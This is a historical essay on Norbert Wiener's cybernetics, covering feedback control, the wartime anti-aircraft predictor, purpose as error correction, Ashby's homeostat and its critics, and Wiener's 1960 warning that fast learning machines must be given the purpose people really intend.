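# Norbert Wiener's cybernetics and its place in the history of decision theory, preference modelling and AI safety

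## Who was Norbert Wiener, and what was cybernetics?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) named the field in a 1948 book. The field's central idea is feedback, the use of information about an action's result to determine the next action. A helmsman uses feedback when he sees the bow drift and turns the wheel to bring it back, and so does a device that slows a steam engine when it runs too fast. Wiener and his colleagues thought the same circular process, described in the same mathematics, could account for much of what nervous systems do.

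Wiener was a child prodigy, taught at home by his father, a specialist in Slavic languages at Harvard. He took a mathematics degree from Tufts at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at eighteen. He joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1920 and stayed for the rest of his career. A 2005 essay in The New York Review of Books describes him as equally at home in pure and applied mathematics. His "Wiener measure" was the first rigorous way to treat the collective behaviour of irregular curves, and he enjoyed turning the problems of engineers and physiologists into mathematics. During the Second World War, his work on predicting the flight of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns drew his attention to feedback. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki he refused any further work for government or industry, and announced this in *The Atlantic Monthly* in January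 1947. He spent much of his remaining life explaining the new technology and its dangers to the public, in works including *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and a 1960 article on machines and their purposes. He died in Stockholm on a lecture trip.

The word "cybernetics" dates from the summer of 1947. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalled that he and his collaborators found every existing term biased towards either machines or living organisms, so they made a new one from the Greek *kybernetes*, "steersman". They had in mind the governor, which holds a steam engine to a steady speed, and the steering engine of a ship, one of the earliest well-developed feedback mechanisms. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had published a paper on governors in 1868, and "governor" comes from the same Greek word through Latin. André-Marie Ampère had used *cybernétique* in 1834 for the science of government.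 The prefix has since spread more widely than the science, into words such as "cyborg" and "cyberspace", which MIT Libraries (2011) trace back to Wiener.

### The circle and the Macy conferences

Wiener's closest collaborator was Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist who ran monthly dinners at Harvard Medical School where a speaker read a paper and the other guests criticized it. The two men believed that the best problems lay between established sciences. Julian Bigelow, an engineer, was Wiener's partner in the anti-aircraft work, and he, Wiener and Rosenblueth published a paper on purpose and feedback in 1943. That year Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, published a mathematical model of nerve cells as logical switches. In the winter of 1943–44, Wiener and John von Neumann, who was helping to design the first electronic computers, called a meeting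 at Princeton to bring the engineers and the physiologists together. Von Neumann had also developed the theory of games, the mathematics of choice among opponents, with the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, came to similar ideas on his own. He had been publishing on them since 1940, according to Ryan's *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008). He built the homeostat, a machine that adjusted itself until it reached a stable state, and in 1956 he wrote the classic textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*.

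Most of these people met at the Macy conferences, ten meetings sponsored by the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation between March 1946 and April 1953 and chaired by McCulloch. At each meeting, a core group of about twenty and a few guests spent two or three days presenting informal papers, arguing and eating together. They included psychologists, psychiatrists and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, as well as the mathematicians. The first meeting was titled "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems", and the name changed repeatedly until 1949, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster proposed that the group adopt Wiener's word, "cybernetics".

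Later accounts often make the conferences seem more unified than they were. According to *The Macy Conferences*, the American Society for Cybernetics' chronology compiled from historians' work, neither Wiener nor von Neumann attended any meeting after 1950, and Ashby attended only one, in 1952. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy sorted the discussions by topic and counted seventeen on whether a logic machine is a good model of the brain and the computer, eleven on human and social communication, at most five on robots, and one on game theory.

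At the opening meeting, Wiener and von Neumann claimed that their theories would be useful to economists, and Wiener named Morgenstern as the group's adviser on economics. But according to the American Society for Cybernetics, no economist attended any of the ten conferences. The statistician Leonard Savage did belong to the core group, and in 1951 he presented a theory of decision that scored outcomes on a single numerical scale. McCulloch objected that real decisions seldom reduce to one dimension. Savage's membership shows that cyberneticians and decision theorists knew each other's work, but it is little evidence of who learned what from whom.

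*A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) notes that only the last five conferences left written proceedings. Historians have therefore had to reconstruct the early meetings, by most accounts the liveliest, from summaries and recollections, some of them unfavourable. Max Delbrück, a geneticist whom von Neumann had wanted in the group, attended once and later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme". When McCulloch wrote up what the ten conferences had agreed on, the most notable agreement he could report was that the members had come to know one another better and to fight fair.

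### How feedback works

A thermostat is a simple example of the whole idea. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the device compares the reading with its set point, the temperature it is meant to maintain. The difference is the error. If the set point is 20 degrees and the room is at 16, the error is 4 degrees, and the device makes a correction by turning on the heat. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats.

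This is closed-loop control, because the effect of the action returns to the controller as its next input. A heater on a timer is open-loop. It runs from six until eight even if the room is already warm, because it has no way to measure the temperature. Open-loop control works well when the designer can foresee the conditions, but closed-loop control can also handle disturbances the designer didn't foresee. In Wiener's example of the steering engine, friction on the tiller widens the gap between the tiller's position and the wheel's, which admits more steam and makes the engine push harder. The ship therefore responds to the wheel in much the same way whether the load is heavy or light.

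Negative feedback acts to reduce the gap between the actual and the desired state. Positive feedback widens it, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. "Negative" refers only to the direction of the correction, and neither term means that the feedback is good or bad.

Gain is how strongly a controller responds to a given error. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a unit can both heat and cool, that the room has no other source of heat or cold, and that at each step the unit changes the temperature by *k* times the current error. The new error is then the old one multiplied by (1 − *k*):

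*e*(next) = (1 − *k*) × *e*(now)

With *k* between 0 and 1, the error shrinks smoothly. Between 1 and 2, the temperature overshoots the set point but settles. Above 2, each correction leaves a bigger error on the other side, and the swings grow without limit. A negative *k* gives positive feedback, and the temperature keeps moving away from the set point in one direction.

Delay is the time between a change in the room and the controller's response to it. Suppose the unit acts on the reading from one step earlier. Without delay, a gain of 1 would bring the room to 20 degrees in one step, but now the temperature swings between 16 and 24 degrees forever, because the unit keeps heating after the room has warmed. One step of delay halves the range of safe gains, from below 2 to below 1.

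| Controller (set point 20) | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.5 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 19.5 | 19.75 |
| Gain 1.5 | 16 | 22 | 19 | 20.5 | 19.75 |
| Gain 2.5 | 16 | 26 | 11 | 33.5 | −0.25 |
| Gain 1, one step of delay | 16 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| Gain −0.5 (positive feedback) | 16 | 14 | 11 | 6.5 | −0.25 |

So negative feedback does not guarantee stability. Engineers knew this well before 1948 and called the oscillation "hunting". Wiener described how, with certain delays, a steering engine whose feedback is too abrupt throws the rudder further and further to each side until the mechanism breaks down.

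The thermostat example also shows why Wiener put communication beside control in his definition. The current from the sensor is tiny compared with the furnace's heat, but it has to carry the temperature accurately and in time, because a bigger furnace cannot make up for a late or noisy signal. Ryan describes this more generally as a shift from the flow of energy to the flow of information.

Somebody outside the loop, however, set the dial to 20 degrees. Researchers who study choice and learning use another vocabulary, most of it from economics and computer science, and much of it concerns such goals. An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to make large or small; the thermostat is built to make the error small. A preference is a ranking of one option over another by a person or group, as when a tenant would rather have a cool room and a low bill than a warm room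 and a high one. Utility is a number assigned to outcomes so that a consistent chooser's choices maximise its expected value, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation, and "heat whenever the room is below 20" is a complete one. A reward is a number that a learning system receives after it acts, scoring how well things went. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

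### Three meanings of "cybernetics"

Writers have used "cybernetics" to mean at least three things, so a claim about its influence may be true of only some of them.

Wiener argued that engineers, physiologists and mathematicians were working on the same problems under different names, and that a common theory of messages and feedback would serve them all. Cybernetics did not last as a separate science. In 1951 Wiener abruptly broke off all contact with McCulloch and his young colleagues, for reasons McCulloch never learned, and so ended his main attempt to join cybernetics to biology. The essay in The New York Review of Books puts more weight on a technical cause. Wiener wrote his theory in the mathematics of continuously varying quantities, while Claude Shannon's theory of communication, also published in 1948, used zeros and ones and was easier to apply. When digital computers spread in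 the following decade, engineers learned Shannon's theory. This explanation is persuasive about the engineers, but it makes Wiener sound more attached to analogue machines than he was. In 1940 he had sent the government a memorandum recommending electronic binary computers. Cybernetics also gained a rival in the study of intelligence when the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 launched their work as "artificial intelligence".

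The online notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996) more bluntly describes the field as a science which "seems to have dissolved into the others". On this view, cybernetics spread perhaps a dozen useful ideas and then had no distinct subject left, because control in animals, machines and societies is similar only at a very general level. Animals, for example, achieve a good deal of control without feedback. In 2021 the writer called this view "a little harsh". He had assumed that people everywhere had learned that control needs a working feedback channel, and he no longer thought so.

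The engineering theory of control is older than Wiener's book and has outlived the cybernetics programme. Maxwell's paper preceded the book by eighty years, and Wiener referred readers to a 1946 textbook by L. A. MacColl for the exact conditions under which feedback fails. Wiener's main additions were a statistical method for finding the best prediction of a noisy signal and the claim that the theory also applied to physiology. By the second edition in 1961, these ideas were so familiar to engineers that he feared the book would "seem trite and commonplace". The subject is now a standard part of engineering, usually called control theory.

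The wider movement in biology and social science used the word in ways furthest from its original meaning. Participants in the Macy conferences founded research centres, and according to the University of Illinois Archives, a "thought collective" spread from New York across the United States, Europe and South America. Its members applied the idea of feedback to families, firms and, in Chile under Salvador Allende, to running the national economy. From the 1960s, von Foerster and others developed a "second-order" cybernetics, which counts the observer as part of the system being observed. A smaller movement still exists and has its own society.

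Wiener had doubted this extension from the start. When Bateson and Mead urged him to turn to social problems, he agreed that societies depend on feedback but declined, because his statistical methods needed long runs of data under steady conditions, which societies do not provide. He argued that figures for the steel industry before and after the Bessemer process describe two different industries, so combining them makes the series longer without adding knowledge.

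The question is what three later fields took from this programme and what they took from elsewhere. Decision theory studies how a consistent chooser should act under uncertainty, preference modelling infers what people want from their choices, and AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of descent, since engineers used the term "feedback" before Wiener did. Attending the same meeting in 1946 is also weak evidence, since people had often brought their ideas with them. Wiener admired von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on games, but described its methods as "closely related to, although distinct from" the subject matter of cybernetics.

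## How was feedback supposed to explain purpose and intelligence?

Wiener and his colleagues proposed that a system acts with a purpose when it uses its distance from a goal to correct its course. They developed this idea while working on a wartime weapon, and later extended it to learning.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

On 20 September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to ask for work (Galison 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). He soon began working on how to hit bombers from the ground. A shell took about 20 seconds to reach a high-flying aircraft, so the gun had to point to where the aircraft would be by then.

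Existing predictors extended the aircraft's course in a straight line. But no pilot flies perfectly straight through moving air, and the crews tracking the aircraft add errors. An error of 5 yards per second in the measured speed puts the predicted position off by 100 yards after 20 seconds. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) reported that he first tried to design a circuit whose output would run ahead of its input. The more accurately it forecast a straight stretch, the more it overshot when the aircraft changed course. He had to trade accuracy against stability, and he needed a number by which to choose the best compromise.

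The obvious number was the count of hits, but he found no manageable way to maximise it. He minimised the mean squared error instead. At each moment this takes the distance between the forecast position and the actual one and squares it, and it then averages the squares over time. In the main test he forecast each coordinate 20 seconds ahead from eleven readings, one second apart:

forecast of *x*(*t*+20) = *w*₀*x*(*t*) + *w*₁*x*(*t*−1) + … + *w*₁₀*x*(*t*−10)

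The best weights depend only on the autocorrelations. The autocorrelation *R*(*s*) is the average product of two readings *s* seconds apart, and it measures how far the present resembles the past. Minimising the mean squared error gives one equation for each reading, so eleven equations fix the eleven weights:

*w*₀*R*(*j*) + *w*₁*R*(*j*−1) + … + *w*₁₀*R*(*j*−10) = *R*(20+*j*), for *j* = 0, 1, …, 10

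When the forecast uses a single reading, the best weight for that reading is *R*(20)/*R*(0). For a quantity that varies around zero, the forecast accounts for 81 per cent of the variation if this ratio is 0.9, but only 1 per cent if it is 0.1. The method assumes that these averages stay much the same from one stretch of flight to the next, which Wiener called a question of fact.

Similar mathematics separates a signal from noise. Suppose a reading is the sum of a true value and an independent tracking error, both averaging zero, with variances *S* and *N*. The estimate with the least mean squared error is the reading multiplied by *S*/(*S*+*N*). If *S* is nine times *N*, the best estimate is 0.9 of the reading, and if they are equal, it is half. Engineers call the general method the Wiener filter. When the whole record is available, the filter applies this fraction separately at each frequency,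 suppressing the frequencies where noise dominates. A live predictor has only past readings, which makes the calculation harder. In the flight records, Wiener found a gap at a period of about 13.5 seconds. He treated the slower variations as the aircraft's own movement and the faster ones as tracking errors.

Wiener acknowledged that Andrei Kolmogorov had worked out an essentially similar method in Russia somewhat earlier. According to History of Information's *Norbert Weiner Formulates Communication Theory as a Statistical Problem*, Claude Shannon credited Wiener's wartime monograph with the first clear statistical formulation of communication theory.

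The predictor did badly. Wiener tested it on two recorded flights from Camp Davis in North Carolina, known as courses 303 and 304, and counted any forecast within 40 yards as a hit. He compared it with a much simpler method from Hendrik Bode of Bell Labs, which extends a straight line from an earlier position through the present one. If the earlier position is from ten seconds ago, the 20-second forecast of each coordinate is three times its present value minus twice its earlier value. In December 1942, Wiener calculated his predictor's weights from course 303. His predictor scored 43 hits on that course to the simple method's 41, but with the same weights it lost by 48 to 53 on course 304. In January 1943 he tried combining the two, using his statistics to correct the sideways errors of Bode's method.

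| Hits in about 165 seconds | Bode, fixed memory point | Bode, memory point 10 seconds back | Bode with Wiener's statistical correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course 303 (curved) | 6 | 22 | 23 |
| Course 304 (straighter) | 35 | 55 | 49 |

The test used only two flights, but it favoured Wiener's method because he scored the January correction on the same flights from which he had drawn its statistics. He accepted the result. An aircraft has a considerable chance to change its flight pattern in 20 seconds, and he thought this mattered more than bad tracking or the short past record. He advised that any further attempt would need tens, and probably hundreds, of recorded courses and could not help in the present war.

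The figures also show how an objective can differ from the purpose behind it. On course 304, Wiener's December forecasts had a slightly smaller mean squared error than the simple method's but produced fewer hits. He had foreseen this problem. A shell that bursts 100 yards from an aircraft is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away, but squaring the errors gives the mile miss about 310 times as much weight. A method can therefore reduce its mean squared error by improving its worst misses without turning any of them into hits.

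In the laboratory the predictor looked much better. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator chased it with another spot, using a control that set the spot's speed instead of its position and had a misleading feel. Bigelow had made the task too hard to do accurately so that the operator's errors would form a track like an aircraft's. The predictor's settings came from statistics of earlier runs. According to KubeDojo's *Chapter 6*, an online history, George Stibitz of Bell Labs saw the machine in July 1942 and wrote in his diary that it "accomplishes miracles" when predicting about two seconds ahead.

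Wiener kept the idea behind this apparatus after he gave up the weapon. The ground crew could observe only the aircraft's motion. If it rocked from side to side every two seconds, the forecast was the same whether the cause was the pilot, a design fault or the wind. Wiener therefore treated pilot and aircraft together as a servomechanism, a feedback device that drives its output towards a target. The gunner and the motors that turned his gun could be analysed in the same way, since they too responded to an error and corrected it after a lag. In Najafi and Galison (2003), an interview also titled *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Galison says the core lesson of the project was that pilot and gunner were servomechanisms within a single system. He also says that the machine learned each pilot's habits afresh on every run. That describes Wiener's aim better than his tests, in which he calculated the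 weights beforehand from whole recorded courses.

### Purpose as error correction

In January 1943, the month of Wiener's last report on the predictor, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published the general theory in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, without mentioning the weapon. Engineers already knew about servomechanisms. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering describes the founding move of cybernetics as generalising them as far as possible, to animals and to human intentions. Many scientists distrusted teleology, or explanation by purposes, because it seemed to make a later event, such as reaching a goal, the cause of an earlier one.

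Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at an object's behaviour, meaning any change in the object relative to its surroundings, and ignored what the object is made of. They sorted behaviour by a series of nested divisions. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for its response. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the energy it controls comes from the air.

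Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A torpedo that steers towards its target behaves purposefully in this sense. A clock does not, even though it serves its owner's purpose, because its movement has no such final condition. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but defended the concept with the example of a man who decides to drink a glass of water. He chooses the goal, and his muscles follow without his choosing which to contract.

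Purposeful behaviour can occur with or without feedback. A homing torpedo corrects its course all the way to the target, but a snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from its eyes to alter the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Yet they also held that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, and then gave the snake as a case of purposeful behaviour without it. The two claims are consistent only if the snake's look at the frog before the strike counts as feedback, but then the word would cover any use of information about a goal.

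Feedback behaviour is predictive if it responds to a forecast. An amoeba follows a source to wherever it is now, but a cat makes a first-order prediction by running towards the place the mouse is about to reach. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, because they have to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can manage. This conjecture was the closest they came to a theory of intelligence, and they offered no experiment to support it.

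On this account, teleology no longer conflicts with ordinary causation. The torpedo's rudder responds to its present error, not to the future collision. The definition covers both machines and organisms, and an outside observer can check whether a system meets it by watching whether the error controls the movement.

### Overshoot and delay

The main evidence from physiology concerned patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. According to KubeDojo, Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any known condition made people overshoot and oscillate when they tried an action such as picking up a glass. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor. A patient with this tremor shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but if he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that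 the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

They blamed the swings on poor damping, which means too little resistance to oscillation. A delayed signal can have the same effect. Let *x*(*t*) be the gap between the hand and its target at step *t*, and let each correction be 1.2 times the measured gap. If the measurement is current, then

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − 1.2*x*(*t*)

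and an error of 1 shrinks to −0.2 and then to 0.04. The hand goes slightly too far and settles. If the correction uses the previous reading instead, then

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − 1.2*x*(*t*−1)

and, from two starting readings of 1, the error runs −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91. Later swings reach −2.55 and 3.33. The rate of growth comes from trying a solution of the form *x*(*t*) = *r*ᵗ, which gives *r*² − *r* + 1.2 = 0. The two solutions are complex numbers, which stand for an oscillation, and each has size √1.2, or about 1.095. The swings therefore grow by nearly 10 per cent a step. For any gain *k* above a quarter the size is √*k*, which explains why one step of delay made a gain of 1 the limit for the thermostat.

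Prediction can correct this fault. A controller that stores its last correction can subtract it from the old reading to calculate the present gap without waiting for a new measurement. As long as nothing else disturbs the hand, the error then shrinks as if there were no delay. Prediction is therefore useful even when the target stands still, a role missing from the 1943 classification, which illustrates prediction with a cat chasing a moving mouse. In 1993 the physiologist Chris Miall and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum makes this kind of prediction to compensate for slow signals from the limbs. Their proposal still links the cerebellum to feedback but changes the cerebellum's role.

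The resemblance between the patient and the machine shows that a faulty feedback loop could cause the tremor, but it is only weak evidence that such a loop does cause it, since many different systems oscillate. A stricter test would be to measure the delay and the strength of correction in patients, calculate the tremor these would produce, and compare it with the actual tremor. Rosenblueth and colleagues reported no such measurements and called their case an analogy.

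### From correcting actions to learning

A torpedo corrects its course by a fixed method, so if its gain is too high, it will overshoot the same way every time. Ashby's homeostat, first described in print in December 1948, had a further loop that changed the machine's wiring.

Ashby's homeostat consisted of four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet's position controlled an electric current that the unit sent to the others, so a push on one magnet moved them all. If a magnet strayed beyond a set limit, a stepping switch changed the strength and direction of that unit's connections, using settings Ashby had taken from random numbers. The four switches had 25 positions each, giving 25⁴, or 390,625, possible arrangements. The machine kept switching until it reached one that brought the magnets back to the centre. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. If an experimenter reversed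 one of the connections, the homeostat changed settings until it was stable again.

A thermostat with the same addition shows how the two loops work. The set point is 20 degrees, and a switch picks a new gain at random whenever the room goes below 10 or above 30. With the unstable gain of 2.5, the room goes from 16 to 26, 11 and 33.5, as before. The last value is above 30, so the switch picks again. If it picks −0.5, which gives positive feedback, the room goes to 40.25 and the switch picks once more. If it then picks 0.8, the temperature falls to 24.05, 20.81 and 20.16, and the gain stays at 0.8. The switch responded only to the room leaving its limits, without any information about why 2.5 and −0.5 failed or whether a higher or lower gain would be better.

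This is a kind of adaptation, and it needs no designer who knows the right wiring in advance. But blind search becomes too slow as the number of parts grows. Suppose each part of a machine has an even chance of getting a good setting on each try, and the machine is stable only when all the parts are right at once. Four parts then need 16 tries on average, and twenty need more than a million. Ashby saw this problem and argued in *Design for a Brain* (1952) that large systems can adapt only if their parts can reach stability more or less separately and keep the good settings they find. According to KubeDojo, he also declined to call the homeostat intelligent.

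Wiener's predictor suggested a quicker method. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener argued that learning machines were as old as cybernetics. A predictor's weights depend on the statistics of what it predicts, gathered over a long period, and he saw no reason why the same machine could not gather those statistics and reset the weights automatically. Such a machine uses its weights to make each forecast and, over a longer period, uses the record of its forecasts to change the weights. The weights are the machine's policy, so this longer loop corrects a policy, whereas the torpedo's loop corrects an action. Wiener could therefore treat learning as feedback at a higher level.

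A forecast error is more informative than the homeostat's limit, because it has a size and a direction. Take a predictor that multiplies a reading by a weight *w*, and let it change the weight after each result by

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + 0.1 × error × reading

If *w* is 0.5 and the reading is 2, the forecast is 1. If the true value is 1.6, the error is 0.6 and the weight rises to 0.62, so the next forecast from the same reading is 1.24. Repeating this correction brings the weight close to 0.8, where the error disappears. Each step moves the weight in the direction that reduces the squared error, so the machine doesn't have to try changes at random.

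Wiener described a more ambitious device that learned to imitate another machine. An engineer feeds the same random noise into a "black box", whose workings he doesn't know, and a set of "white boxes" that he understands. The average product of the black box's output and a white box's output shows how much that white box should contribute to the copy. With suitable feedback, each white box can adjust its own contribution until the set as a whole behaves like the black box, even if its internal workings are quite different. Wiener also pointed to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which reset the weights it used to compare moves based on won and lost games.

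Such devices supported his account better than the patient with the glass did, because engineers could build them and measure the improvement. But they supported something narrower than a theory of intelligence. In every case a person had already decided what the machine would measure, what it could adjust and what counted as success.

### The objections of Taylor and Jonas

In 1950 Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected that an observer cannot identify purpose from behaviour alone. He argued that almost anything could have a purpose by the 1943 definition. A clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve would qualify, because it reaches a final condition in a definite relation to another event. So would a brick that falls from a building and kills a passer-by. A roulette wheel, the 1943 example of a machine without purpose, would become purposeful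 if somebody weighted its rim with lead. Taylor thought the definition did not match what people ordinarily mean by "purpose". When people say that a man is looking for his keys, they are referring to what he wants and believes, which the man himself does not learn by watching his own movements.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). As Najafi and Galison recount, they accepted that the weighted wheel was purposeful, but called it passive, unlike the guided missile or the predictor. They also insisted that, as objects of scientific study, human beings do not differ from machines. Calling the wheel both purposeful and passive contradicts their 1943 scheme, which defined purposeful behaviour as a kind of active behaviour.

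Their narrower definition, control by negative feedback, gave them a better answer. It suggests testing for purpose by disturbing the object and seeing whether it compensates. If the passer-by steps two yards to the left, the brick does not swerve. If someone sets the clock back an hour, the clock does nothing to ensure that it still breaks down at midnight. The torpedo does turn when its target turns. Taylor's examples therefore count against the broad definition but not the narrow one.

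The narrow definition also has a problem, which the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1959, because a goal need not exist. If a cat waits at a hole that the mouse has already left, there is no object whose distance could supply the error signal. A defender can say that the cat compares the world with an internal representation of a mouse. That may well be right, but it gives up the original method of ignoring what is inside the behaving object.

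Behaviour can also leave a system's goal unclear. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees might be controlling the room's temperature or only the sensor's. Holding a candle under the sensor shows that it controls only the sensor's, because the heating goes off while the room grows cold. But in ordinary conditions the two goals produce the same behaviour, so an observer who hadn't run such a test would have no reason to prefer one description to the other.

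Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, made a different objection in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. A torpedo can use its sensor and rudder to steer itself into a ship, but it serves the purpose of the crew who fired it and has none of its own. Jonas held that the cyberneticians had reduced an animal to senses, muscles and a connection between them, and had left out need. An animal must keep taking in food and air to exist at all, so it has something at stake in whether it succeeds, whereas a machine can stand idle for a year and still exist.

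Jonas denies that guidance by feedback is enough for a purpose of one's own, though his argument does not challenge the claim that feedback guides an animal's movements. One could reply by building a robot that has to find its own power supply or stop working, which would remove most or all of the difference about standing idle. Jonas could still answer that nothing matters to the robot, and that its breakdown is a loss only to its owner. This disagreement could not be settled by recording the robot's inputs and outputs. Wiener counted that as a reason to drop the question, since he saw no scientific use for a mental state beyond what behaviour shows, while Jonas thought it showed that the method had excluded what it was supposed to explain.

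### Where the goal comes from

Even if Wiener is right about all this, feedback doesn't explain why a system has one goal and not another. It explains how a thermostat reaches 20 degrees, but it would work just as well at 15 or 30, and there is no error to correct until the thermostat has a set point.

In living things, the set point can move. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* credits Walter Cannon, the physiologist who coined the term "homeostasis" for the body's steady internal conditions, with pointing out that demands on a system may alter its set point. In a fever, for example, the body maintains a higher temperature than usual, so the patient shivers although he is already hot. A higher loop, perhaps one that raises the set point in response to infection, could explain the change, but that loop needs a standard too. The homeostat has the same structure,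 since its switches could change the wiring but not the limits that counted as failure.

Evolution can stop the regress for organisms. Animals whose bodies held a fatal temperature left no descendants, so the survivors inherited workable limits. Ashby took this view and treated the quantities an animal must keep within bounds as fixed by heredity. This explains body temperature well, but it explains much less about why a person wants to prove a theorem or win an argument. It also relies on natural selection to explain the limits, with feedback only as the means of staying within them.

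Feedback also gives no rule for choosing between goals. A tenant who wants a warm room and a low bill has two errors to reduce, and reducing one increases the other. Somebody has to decide how much money each extra degree is worth. Some problems also provide no useful error until they are over. A person halfway through a proof usually cannot measure how far is left, and may have to abandon a promising line and start again. The 1943 classification distinguishes orders of prediction, but it does not explain how a system searches among possible steps or reasons about them. McCulloch and Pitts approached reasoning separately, through their logical model of nerve cells.

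Engineers chose the goals of Wiener's and Ashby's machines. Ashby set the limits beyond which a magnet in his homeostat counted as having moved too far. Wiener wanted anti-aircraft shells to hit their targets, but he designed his predictor to minimize squared error because he could calculate with it.

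## What did Wiener warn of in the 1960s, and who listened?

Wiener tested his anti-aircraft predictor on recorded flights, so he learned before any gunner relied on it that its objective was a poor substitute for hits. By the end of the 1950s he was worried about machines whose faults people would not discover before relying on them. He described the danger in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* printed an adapted version on 6 May 1960. He argued that people may be unable to correct a machine in time if it learns and acts faster than they can follow, so they must give it the right purpose at the start.

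### The argument of 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He disagreed with the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it is doing.

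Wiener accepted that people may in principle be able to work out how any machine they build behaves, but he warned that this could take them years. The machine may finish its task much sooner, and criticism would then come too late to change the result. He compared the problem to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver has time to react.

Learning makes the problem worse. The simplest game-playing machine scores every possible move with fixed weights, so its opponents soon find its weak points. A machine at the next level adjusts the weights after reviewing its past games. Wiener saw no definite limit to how many levels engineers might add, although he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. As this kind of programming advances, designers lose track of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, and of what its moves are for. This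 makes it harder to foresee harmful side effects while they can still intervene.

Intervening is a feedback process, so it depends on information. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, an off switch may not help someone who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

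To use invented figures, suppose the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it can sell. If the owner finds out after six months, he has about 1.8 million unsold bottles. If he finds out after a week, he has 70,000. A faster way of stopping the machinery would reduce either total very little, because the surplus builds up before he knows about it.

Wiener concluded that if people use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for them to interfere, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning applies to two faults in combination, because a wrong purpose does limited harm if somebody can see the harm building up and stop the machine, and a machine that nobody can stop is much less worrying if its purpose is right. Wiener gives no method in the article for getting the purpose right, and he says little about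 the alternative of making the machine pause for inspection.

### What Samuel's program had shown

Wiener's main evidence that a machine could surpass its maker came from Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had programmed a computer to play checkers. The program looked a few moves ahead, assuming each side would choose its best reply. It could not follow most games to the end, so it scored the positions where it stopped. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move.

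Changing the weights used to score board positions can change which move scores best. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener imagined weights of 9 for command of the board, 4 for mobility and 4 for the number of pieces, which might have been 10, 3 and 2 instead. If one move leads to a position that scores 2 for command and nothing else, and another to a position that scores 1 for command, 2 for mobility and 1 for pieces, the second move scores higher with the first set of weights (21 to 18), but the first move scores higher with the other set (20 to 18).

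| Weights (command, mobility, pieces) | First move | Second move | Program plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 4 | 18 | 9 + 8 + 4 = 21 | Second move |
| 10, 3, 2 | 20 | 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 | First move |

The program changes its choice although nobody has told it anything new about either move.

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, studied two ways of learning. In one, rote learning, the program stored the positions it met along with their scores. When a stored position turned up again at the edge of a search, its score already reflected an earlier search, so the program in effect searched further ahead. After saving about 53,000 positions, it played like a better-than-average novice and was strongest in the opening and the endgame.

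The other way was to adjust the weights. Samuel had two versions of the program play each other, one with weights fixed for the whole game and one that adjusted its weights after each move. The adjusting version compared its score for the current position with the score it got by looking ahead from that position, then shifted its weights to bring the two closer together. The difference between the scores acted as an error signal, like the forecast error in Wiener's learning predictor. If the adjusting version won, Samuel copied its weights into the fixed one. If it kept losing, he had the program make an arbitrary change to its weights and try again.

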